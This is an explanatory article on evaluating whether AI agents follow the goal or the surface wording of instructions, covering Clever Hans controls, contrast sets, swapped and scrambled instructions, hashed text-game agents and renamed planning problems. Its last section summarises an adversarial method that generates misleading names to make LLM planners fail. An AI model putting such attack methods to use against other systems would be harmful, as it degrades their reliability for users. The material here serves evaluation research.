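# Testing whether AI agents pursue the goal or the wording of their instructions

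## The question, and three ways of testing it

An AI agent is a program that works towards a result by repeatedly reading its situation, picking an action and observing what happened. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a text game, a web shop, a folder of code or a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. The instruction is the text that sets the task. Researchers usually grade an agent by its success rate, the share of attempts that pass the task's own check.

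Agents are commonly trained in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, each attempt receives a reward score, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. In trajectory fine-tuning, developers train a model on recordings of a stronger agent doing the tasks. With both methods, the model learns whatever accompanied success. Some of this defines the goal, and the rest is incidental, such as a word, a name, a format or the layout of a room. These incidental features are called surface cues.

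An agent that opens the right cupboard nine times in ten may have worked out what the user wanted, but it may also be reacting to the word "cupboard" as it did in training, or it may open that cupboard in that kitchen whatever the user asks for. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a measurement problem. An agent that has learned what its tools do and an agent that has memorised which tool names follow one another can earn identical scores, as long as the test uses the same names as the training. More test items of the same sort won't distinguish them, so the tester has to change something and check whether the agent still succeeds.

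"Literal instruction anchoring" is one possible name, though not an established one, for behaviour tied to the words and names in an instruction instead of the goal they express. It can cover three largely unrelated failures. Dependence on wording means that an agent succeeds with familiar words but fails with other words for the same thing. Instruction neglect means that it acts on the scene or on habit, regardless of the instruction. Literal execution means that it understands the request but does only what the request states, even when the environment shows that the goal needs more. A robot that ignores its instructions needs a different fix from a coding agent that follows them too literally, and a test that detects one failure can easily miss the other.

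### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same problem with a horse named Hans. He belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, and tapped out the answers to sums, dates and spelling questions with his hoof. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. Anyone judging by success rate alone would have concluded that Hans could count. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then found out what the horse was responding to.

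Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, first tested whether the horse could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. He had cards with numerals held up so that only Hans could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the card. The two kinds of trial alternated, using the same cards. When Hans was shown an 8 that von Osten had not seen, he tapped 14, but he tapped 8 once von Osten had seen it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. A horse that could read or add could still have solved these problems when no person knew the answer.

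Pfungst tested how that person's knowledge reached the horse. Hans answered just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even in his mind, which counted against von Osten's belief that the horse could hear silent questions. Pfungst then tested sight by fitting Hans with large blinders and standing either inside or outside the horse's field of view. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

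In another 11 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had managed a glimpse, and Pfungst counted these separately. This mattered because a control that lets some of the cue through can be worse than no control. In earlier trials with smaller blinders, Hans answered correctly 24% of the time when he certainly could not see, 82% when he could, and 72% in the 39 doubtful cases. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as unseen, which raises the "unseen" score to about 53% and makes Hans seem to be doing arithmetic.

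Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Questioners bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, which made Hans start tapping. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, which made him stop. None of them knew they were doing it. Finally, Pfungst deliberately gave the signal at the wrong time. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

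Hiding the answer had shown that Hans needed a human who knew it, and the blinders had shown that he needed to see that person. The false signals indicated a different answer from the question's correct one, so Hans's response showed which he was following. All three tests are Clever Hans controls, which remove a suspected cue, or separate it from the right answer, while the task stays solvable.

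The same worry applies to AI benchmarks. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on little more than the words and word pairs in the questions of nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks. These classifiers cannot reason about law or causation, yet on several of the benchmarks they predicted the correct answers well above chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence on whether large language models use the same patterns inconclusive. Showing that a model uses an available cue takes something like Pfungst's false signals.

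### Contrast sets and invariance tests

For language systems, two papers from 2020 supply the tools. One changes the right answer and the other leaves it alone.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses gaps in datasets that let models do well with crude rules. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur where the first sentence implies the second, so a model can learn to answer "no" whenever it sees "cat". The paper proposes contrast sets, groups of near-identical items that experts create by editing an original test item by hand, usually changing the correct answer. Experts keep the edits small so that any crude cues in the original remain, and when the answer changes, those cues point to the wrong one.

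One of their examples comes from a task in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence, which is true, says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false, though almost every word stays the same.

Gardner and colleagues score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. On the photograph task, LXMERT, a strong model at the time, had 76.4% accuracy on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, but its consistency was only 30.1%. Consistency is lower partly because it is harder to get three answers right than one. The sets held about three items each, and if LXMERT's results on the items in a set had been independent of each other,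 it would have got roughly 27% of sets entirely right, only slightly below its actual score. A model that either understood a scene or didn't would have tended to get whole sets right or wrong, so its consistency would have been higher.

The edited items might simply have been harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of their ten datasets, not including the photographs, by having team members answer items that others on the team had written. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues also note that although failing a contrast set shows that a model has the wrong rule, a model can pass without having the right one, because no set contains every nearby case. The same limit applies to every test of this kind.

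The other tool is CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. Its invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, if a program rates the mood of messages sent to airlines, replacing one city with another should not change the rating. Google's commercial program failed on 20.8% of such swaps. CheckList's directional test makes a change that should shift the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not make the rating more positive. Google's program failed 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Both tests compare a system's outputs before and after the change, so they don't need an answer key and take much less work than contrast sets.

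An agent's output is a sequence of actions, and two quite different sequences may both be acceptable. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares end states, and pairs two requests if they should leave the system in the same condition, such as with a meeting booked, whatever happens on the way. A test also needs a rule for deciding when two requests count as the same. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) has a usable one for household chores. Its human judges accept a rewording if it keeps the same object, place, handling (cleaned, heated or cooled) and count, and reject it if any of these changes or becomes too vague to tell.

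### Why one kind of change is not enough

A little notation makes the logic easier to check. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let i be the instruction and E the environment. Write G(i, E) for the set of end states that fulfil the instruction in that environment. The success rate is then

S(i, E) = the probability that π, given i in E, finishes in G(i, E).

A change turns i and E into i′ and E′. It is meaning-preserving if G(i′, E′) = G(i, E), apart from any new labels. A paraphrase alters i alone; renaming the objects alters both. An invariance test expects

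S(i′, E′) ≈ S(i, E).

The simplest way to change the instruction's meaning is to swap the target and keep the scene, so that E′ = E and no end state lies in both G(i, E) and G(i′, E). An agent that pursues the goal should still have a high S(i′, E), but it must reach a different end state to do so.

If an agent ignores its instruction i, its actions depend only on E, so its probability of finishing in any given state is the same for every instruction. A paraphrase i′ also leaves the goal set unchanged, so S(i′, E) = S(i, E) exactly. The agent therefore passes every paraphrase test, and scores better than an agent that reads its instruction but sometimes misunderstands a word.

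The swap exposes it. Since the two goal sets do not overlap and the agent behaves alike under both instructions,

S(i, E) + S(i′, E) ≤ 1.

If it succeeds 98% of the time on the original task, it can succeed at most 2% of the time on the swapped task. With n mutually exclusive goals in one scene, its average success rate cannot exceed 1/n.

An agent can perform steadily when its instructions are reworded because it ignores them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured a robot policy that kept 97 to 100% of its success when gibberish replaced the instruction, and completed a swapped task in 0 to 1% of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording affected robots surprisingly little. They considered three explanations, including good language skills, and tests with blank and swapped instructions suggested that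 the robots were neglecting the instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, use both kinds of test for this reason, and report that paraphrases reduced a robot policy's success only where that success depended on the instruction.

Swaps alone are also not enough, because an agent could use a lookup table that matches exact sentences to stored routines. It would behave perfectly when one of these sentences was swapped for another, but fail if either was reworded.

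Stability is also not a virtue by itself, since an agent that always fails is perfectly stable. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance as giving equivalent solutions to a problem and to its transformed version, whether or not those solutions are right. The most stable model in the study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave stable responses in 79.6% of cases, but its average similarity to the reference solutions was 0.514. Hermes-4-70B was stable in only 50.7% of cases but averaged 0.667. An invariance result is therefore only meaningful alongside the agent's success rate on the original items and a rerun of those items unchanged, which the study includes to measure how much answers vary by chance.

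### "Bring the key to the red door"

Suppose a text game has one room, with a key on the table, a red door on the left and a blue door on the right. In training, the instruction was always "bring the key to the red door", and the red door was always on the left. After training, four agents succeed 100% of the time. The first works out what the user wants and does it. The second runs a stored routine whenever it sees the words "key" and "red". The third picks up whatever is on the table and walks left. The fourth understands any reasonable sentence, carries the named object to the named door, drops it and stops.

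The first test is to rename the key. The game now calls it a "dax" and explains that a dax opens locks, and the instruction asks for the dax. Gu and colleagues do the same to agents' tools, replacing the name of each action with a synonym or a meaningless symbol while keeping its description and effect the same. In the toy room, the agent with the stored routine looks for a key, finds none and stalls, while the other three carry on. A paraphrase such as "the red door is where the key should go" may also make that agent fail, but only if its routine needs more than the words "red" and "key". "Take the thing that unlocks doors to the crimson one" will certainly make it fail, because it contains neither word.

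With scrambled instructions, by contrast, continued success is the bad sign. If nonsense letters replace the whole instruction, an agent that relies on reading it must guess between two doors, so its success rate should fall to about 50%, while the agent that walks left stays at 100%. Milder scrambling is harder to interpret. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes shuffled word order, masked words and a single generic command such as "do something", and each removes different information. The shuffled instruction "Door red the key to bring the" still contains both trigger words, and a competent reader could also reconstruct the original.

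Next, the user asks for the blue door. The agent that walks left goes to the red one, so its success rate drops from 100% to 0, as the inequality requires. The agent with the stored routine goes to the blue door only if it also has a routine for "blue". The other agents all go to the blue door.

Nothing so far catches the agent that drops the key and stops. One way to catch it is to hang a notice on the red door explaining that cleaners throw away anything on the floor each evening, so keys go through the slot. The instruction does not mention the slot. An agent that pursues the goal reads the notice and puts the key through the slot, while a literal agent follows the wording and leaves the key on the floor. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such omissions into software and research tasks. It separates the requirements the user states from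 the true requirements of the task, and says an agent executes literally when its working estimate of the requirements never moves beyond the stated ones. The test is fair only if the agent can find the missing requirement in the environment, so leaving the key on the floor would not be a fault if there were no notice.

The table gives the predictions for an agent that starts with a high success rate. "Holds" means the rate stays near that level.

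| Explanation of the success | Renaming | Scrambling into nonsense | Paraphrase | Swapped target | Omitted requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Holds | Falls to chance | Holds | Reaches the new target | Meets it, if the evidence is within reach |
| Dependence on wording | Falls | Falls | Falls, once the familiar words are gone | Reaches the new target only if familiar words name it | Usually misses it |
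| Instruction neglect | Holds, unless the habit includes the old names | Holds | Holds | Goes for the old target | Meets it only if habit happens to |
| Literal execution | Holds | Falls to chance | Holds | Reaches the new target | Misses it |

No single change distinguishes all four. Renaming and paraphrasing detect dependence on wording, and a swapped target or a nonsense instruction detects neglect. Only omitting a requirement distinguishes literal execution from goal pursuit. A study that runs just one of these tests can therefore rule out at most one alternative to the claim that its agent "understands instructions".

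The predictions assume pure types, but real agents are mixtures of them. An agent may read the instruction in one scene and act from habit in another, or depend on the names of its tools but not on the phrasing of the request. Its success rate will then fall between the predicted rates. An agent may also score low because it can't carry out the task, for example if it understands that the key belongs in the slot but can't operate the slot.

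Even an agent that goes for the old target may have been affected by the new instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), robot policies kept preferring the original target after the instruction had changed. The new words did shift the policies' intermediate predictions of what to do next, but not enough to redirect the arm. Random sentences generally shifted those predictions most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene. Instruction neglect therefore describes behaviour and leaves open how far the instruction's influence reached inside the system.

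## Text-adventure agents whose words were replaced by codes

In a text adventure, the game describes a place in words, the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the game describes the result. In Zork I, Infocom's 1980 game, the player explores an underground empire and collects treasures, earning up to 350 points. An agent perceives and acts in these games only through text, so researchers adopted them as a test of language understanding. In 2021, three researchers replaced all the text with meaningless codes and trained an agent on those. It scored about as well as an agent that received the words.

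### The games and the agent

The games came from Jericho, software that Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues built to connect learning agents to text adventures written for people (*Interactive Fiction Games*, 2019). The agent's reward is the points it scores in the game. Hausknecht and colleagues argued that the games require common sense as well as language. For example, a person who finds a locked chest looks for a key, but an agent without common sense has no reason to try opening the chest rather than eating it.

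Typing commands is hard for a learning agent. A 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Jericho can therefore supply a list of valid actions. It fills the blanks in the game's command templates, such as "put _ in _", with objects that are present. It then tries each command from the same saved game and lists those that change the state of the game world. Hausknecht and colleagues call this aid a handicap and ask researchers to report when they use it.

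The agent was a deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), a design that He, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. One neural network turns the text of the current observation, o, into a list of numbers (a vector), and another does the same for the text of one available action, a. The DRRN combines the two vectors into a single value, Q(o, a), which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. It repeats the calculation for every available action, then picks one at random, strongly favouring those with high values.

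The values start out as guesses. After each move, training pushes Q(o, a) towards

r + γ max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Over many games, the value of a treasure spreads back to the commands that lead to it.

Ji He and colleagues had already checked whether the DRRN depended on exact wording. Two people paraphrased nearly all the actions in a game called "Machine of Death", and a trained agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. They concluded that the agent was "extracting meaning rather than simply memorizing strings of text". But the test was lenient, because the scene descriptions stayed the same, the agent never had more than nine actions to choose from, and over four fifths of the words in the paraphrases were already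 in its vocabulary. This version of the DRRN also ignored word order. When "Look up" became "Turn up and look", which contains both original words, the value the agent assigned to the action rose only from 16.6 to 17.5.

### Taking the meaning out

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, went further and removed the words altogether. Their ordinary DRRN computes

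Q(o, a) = g(f₁(o), f₂(a)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the networks that encode the text and g is the network that combines the results. All three learn during training. In the condition called HASH, a fixed function f replaces both encoders:

f(x) = G(h(x)).

Here h is a hash function, which turns any string of text into an integer, and G uses that integer as the seed for a vector of random numbers. The same text always gets the same vector, and only g is trained. In the paper's illustration, the description of Zork's living room becomes 0x6fc and "move rug" becomes 0x3a04.

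HASH removes the similarity between sentences as well as the meaning of their words. An ordinary encoder tends to give similar sentences similar vectors, so what the agent learns about one partly carries over to the other. Under HASH, changing a single word produces an unrelated vector, so nothing carries over.

Another condition, MIN-OB, left the actions in English but reduced each observation to the location's name, such as "Living Room". Yao and colleagues left out games in which the DRRN could not score and trained each kind of agent three times on each of 12 Jericho games. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the final score was the average over the last 100 playthroughs. To compare games, they divided each score by the game's maximum.

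| What the agent received | Average final score, 12 games | Average of best scores seen | Pentari (maximum 70) | Zork I (maximum 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 | 0.38 | 26.5 | 39.4 |
| Codes (HASH) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 51.9 | 35.5 |
| Location name, with actions in English (MIN-OB) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 21.7 | 29 |

The agent given codes did better than the agent given text on five games, equally well on six, and worse on one, Zork I. Most of its lead in average score comes from Pentari, where its score was nearly double the text agent's. Without Pentari, both agents average about 0.20, so the safer conclusion is that the codes did no harm.

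The MIN-OB agent's highest scores were almost as high as the other agents', but it could not reach them reliably. A location name stays the same when the player moves the rug, whereas a code changes whenever the description does. The agent evidently needed observations that let it distinguish between situations, and random numbers were enough for that.

### Why codes were enough

Yao and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same game. A given situation usually produced the same text, and therefore the same code, every time the agent reached it. The list of valid actions excluded the billions of useless commands, and the agent had 100,000 steps to try the remaining codes, record which ones led to points and repeat them. A person would probably find the game unplayable in this form, because people rely on knowing what a rug or a trapdoor is.

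The main runs also kept the games' random events the same in every playthrough, which makes memorising easier. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each game once more with random events that varied. Scores fell to about 0.17 both for agents given text and for agents given codes.

An agent that has learned some language should have an advantage when moving to a new game, so the researchers also tested transfer from Zork I to Zork III, the most similar pair in the collection. They froze the encoders trained on Zork I and retrained the rest of the network on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The agent with codes scored about 0.3 out of 7. It was in effect starting from scratch, because its codes had never contained anything learned. The ordinary DRRN did worse, apparently because its encoders had become so specialised in predicting Zork I's rewards that they hindered it on Zork III.

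A variant with an extra training task did much better. The task used the same encoders to work out which action had led from one observation to the next and to spell that action out in words. The variant scored about 1 on Zork III, compared with about 0.4 for agents trained from scratch on that game for ten times as long. So text can help an agent in a new game, but the usual training did little to make the DRRN learn anything that would carry over.

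Yao and colleagues trained the HASH agent on codes from the first step. They did not train an agent on English and then switch it to codes, which would almost certainly have ruined its play. The ordinary DRRN may therefore have used some of the meaning in its text, even though an agent could do equally well without any. The agents also never received an instruction. Points defined the goal, and the codes replaced only observations and actions. In the earlier notation, there was no i to change, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent depends on the wording of a request or ignores it. It tests whether the tasks require language, and agents could play these to the same standard without it.

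### The 2022 reply

A year later, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) argued that text and codes are good for different things. If two observations differ only in whether the player has a lantern, a text encoder may give them nearly the same vector, even though going underground without the lantern means death. Codes give them distinct representations. Codes can also act as a memory, because a code can stand for everything the agent has seen so far, including a lantern in another room that the current description does not mention.

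Their agent records its location and the latest description of every room it has visited. It turns this record into codes and adds them to the DRRN's usual text vectors. On six games, the average score rose from 0.28 for the plain DRRN to 0.36, a gain of 29%. However, the 2021 agent with codes alone had already averaged 0.34 on these games, so combining codes with text added little. The new agent also had a better mechanism for reading text and the extra training task from 2021. Removing either of these lowered its score on Zork I, so the 29% gain is not due to the added codes alone.

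Gu, Yao and colleagues then removed the text encoders and left only codes. The average fell to 0.21, and the Zork I score fell from 51.2 to 4.1. Giving the agent a code for the game's exact internal state raised the average only to 0.22. They read this as confirming that language matters, because a text encoder lets an agent treat similar situations similarly.

Codes alone reached 0.34 in the 2021 experiment but only 0.21 in the 2022 one, and Gu, Yao and colleagues point to a difference in the codes that may explain the gap. The 2021 agent had separate codes for the game's latest message, the inventory and the room description, so two situations with the same inventory shared part of their representation. In the 2022 test the codes summed up much larger parts of the world, so opening one window could make a familiar situation look entirely new. This suggests that the agent needed some overlap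 between similar situations, which English provides but several small codes can provide too. The drop to 0.21 is therefore weak evidence that the agent needed the meaning of the words.

### Language models in text games

Agents built on large language models now write their own commands, usually with no training on the particular game. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave such agents 100 steps in each of 54 Jericho games, and the best average score was 13.4%. On four collections of computer-generated or purpose-built games, the best averages were between 82% and 100%. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) allowed 500 steps in each of 25 Infocom games and let agents return to saved positions. GPT-5 averaged 37.8% progress, measured by the essential puzzles solved, and 70.0% when it also had the games' official hint booklets. The hints are often cryptic, and a player has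 to work out where each one applies. The hints would have been useless in unfamiliar codes, so GPT-5 was getting something from the language.

In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had several chatbots play Zork I with either a minimal prompt or detailed guidance from the original manual. The guidance did not improve their scores, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only about 75 of the 350 points. All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them.

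Language models may also have been trained on text about the games. Solutions to Zork have been online for decades, and Aiken (2026), in *zork-bench*, describes models that enter the game's "loud room" and immediately type "echo", which solves the puzzle there. Such a model does use the words, but as a cue for recalling a walkthrough. To prevent this, Aiken's software can change the facts of the game, for example by turning a jewelled egg in a tree into a pot of gold under a mushroom. Aiken has deferred the results of that test to a later post.

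Nobody seems to have repeated the full hashing experiment on a language-model agent, but two studies come close by using invented words. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Rably, Inat Aphone* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) replaced words in a game about moving household objects. At the easy level, "put the book on the shelf" might become "aphon decte on stord", with an explanation of the verb. At the hard level, the game used invented words for every object, room, state and action. The prompt listed the new verbs without explaining them, so the agent had to learn what they did from the game's responses.

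Claude 3.7 completed all the easy and medium tasks and 15 of the 16 hard ones. DeepSeek-v3 completed 44% of the easy tasks, 25% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. These agents had at most 50 turns to learn the new words, so Claude's success differs from memorising codes over 100,000 steps. But the levels differ in more than vocabulary. The hard level has only four rooms in a row and no hidden objects, and o3-mini scored twice as high there as at the medium level. Claude also did better with invented words than on the basic tasks in ordinary English, where it completed 75 to 81%.

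*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing the names while keeping the structure of the tasks. The agent reads accounts of earlier quests, works out which weapon or ritual defeats which kind of guardian, and then has to carry out the quest. The names are either ordinary fantasy terms or meaningless labels such as "krev_A". The change made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with the meaningless names on tasks about choosing the right item. But the rules are arbitrary, so an agent would gain no advantage from understanding the ordinary names. Nothing about the word "ranger", for example, suggests that a ranger is vulnerable to a colossal weapon.

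## Planning problems with renamed actions and objects

Ordinary names can help an agent in planning problems, unlike in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, because anyone who reads "pick up the block" knows roughly what the action does and when it is possible. Researchers can remove this help by renaming the actions and objects. The problem stays solvable because its written rules still define every name, so the agent does not need the thousands of attempts that the text-adventure agents needed to learn what each code did.

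### One problem in three vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic exercise in AI planning. Several blocks stand on a table, some stacked, and a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange them. A planning problem describes each situation as a list of facts, and Blocksworld uses five kinds: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing is on it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal lists the facts that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes them true.

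For example, "unstack x from y" requires that x is on y, that x is clear and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding x and y is clear, while the three preconditions are no longer true. In general, let s be the set of facts that are true now. An action a is possible if s contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the new set

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true.

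Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, print one four-block problem in three vocabularies. The blue block is on the orange block, the red and yellow blocks stand separately on the table, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The misleading version, known as Mystery Blocksworld, uses real words with unrelated meanings. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". The goal is now that object c craves object b. The third version uses random strings. The same four steps solve all three:

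| Ordinary words | Misleading words | Meaningless strings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 | The hand is holding blue, and orange is clear |
| Put down blue | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 | Blue is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 | The hand is holding orange |
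| Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 | Orange is on blue |

A reader who has never heard of Blocksworld can check the misleading version by applying its rules. "Feast b from c" requires "b craves c", "province b" and "harmony", all of which are true at the start. It produces "pain b" and "province c". "Succumb b" requires "pain b" and restores "harmony", which makes "attack c" possible. "Attack c" produces "pain c", and "overcome c from b" then produces "c craves b".

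Any plan that solves a planning problem still works after both are renamed, as long as the renaming is consistent and no two things share a name. If the original preconditions are true, so are the renamed ones, and each action leads to the renamed version of the original result. Renaming therefore strictly preserves meaning. It makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the formal rules. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowing the domain.

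### The early results

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows how many GPT-4 solved from English descriptions.

| Help in the prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
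| One example that tracks the facts after every step | 214 | 54 | Not reported |

Valmeekam and colleagues argued that reasoning from the stated rules should work equally well when the names are changed. Since GPT-4 did much worse with changed names, they attributed its successes to "pattern matching rather than reasoning". GPT-4 had presumably seen many texts in which someone unstacks a block and then puts it down, and could produce similar sequences without checking the rules. Tests with feedback from an automatic checker also supported this explanation. Over up to 15 rounds of corrections, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems that it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 with misleading names.

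The English prompts differed in more than their names, however. The ordinary version explained the rules in everyday sentences, while the misleading version listed preconditions and effects. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the problems in a formal planning language, using the same layout for both versions. GPT-4 solved 106 with ordinary names and 3 with misleading ones, so the difference in layout does not explain the collapse. The study also gave 50 people a problem with ordinary names, which 39 of them solved, but it did not test people on the renamed problems.

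In the 2024 follow-up study, the best conventional language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems with ordinary names but still only 0.8% of those with misleading names. The study also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. Its average time per problem was 40 seconds with ordinary names, 83 with misleading names and 111 with random strings. A model that only retrieved familiar plans should have failed nearly all the renamed problems, as earlier models had.

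### Harder problems and newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The paper's latest version, from 2026, covers 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For the obfuscated version of the tasks, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

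| System | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

When names were replaced with random strings, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer, a drop of 14 tasks, which is small enough that chance could have affected it. It still nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 planning competition. An earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more Blocksworld tasks with random strings (39) than with ordinary names (35).

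Recalling known domains cannot explain most of Gemini's success on the renamed problems. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. After the renaming, the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four, which it never identified. Recognising a domain therefore gave it no visible advantage.

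The unfamiliar names in the obfuscated tasks led Gemini to use substantially more reasoning tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. Corrêa and colleagues plot the counts without giving an average, but some attempts reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that reaches such a limit may fail on a problem it could have solved with more tokens.

### Keeping the structure fixed

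A difference in scores between two sets of problems may only mean that one set was harder. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separate structural complexity from the readability of the names. They define structural complexity as the length of the shortest plan, which an exhaustive search can find for small problems. An old planning formula, which assumes that actions never make any fact false, can estimate this length without solving the problem. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths across three domains. They were about as good in a version of Blocksworld with uninformative names, as expected, since the formula does not depend on vocabulary.

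The researchers then took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, a conventional language model, solved 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced. As more names were replaced, it solved 62.5%, 47.5% and 37.5%, then 40.0% with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible when all the names were replaced.

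That is a fall from 27 solved problems to 16, and since the problems were otherwise identical, the names must be responsible. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the individual steps. Two strict rules also make the fall harder to explain. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens, which left little room for working out unfamiliar names, and a correct plan that reverted to the ordinary words counted as a failure. Debnath and colleagues therefore show that names affect success independently of structure, but not whether Qwen relied on the ordinary names or had trouble decoding the new ones.

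### Misleading names and meaningless names

Meaningless and misleading names both remove the help a model gets from familiar names, but misleading names also add a meaning that the model has to ignore. If only the missing help mattered, both should reduce performance by similar amounts.

In a related task, all four models tested were least accurate when names were replaced with unrelated dictionary words. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, had the models work out the state of a game after five moves, using formal rules for 35 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the state exactly right 73.4% of the time with the original names, 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", and 52.3% with dictionary words. The order of random strings and placeholders varied between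 models, and Świechowski and colleagues suggest that placeholders are easy to mix up because they look so alike.

Some misleading names reduce planners' success much more than others. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to propose names that make planners fail, and used a solver to confirm that each renamed problem was still solvable. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success fell from 89% to 56% with random English words and to 33% with the optimised names. o4-mini's fell from 92% to 44% with random words and to 40% with the optimised names. When the small model was asked for deceptive names before this training, its names lowered o4-mini's success only to 72%, a smaller drop than random words caused.

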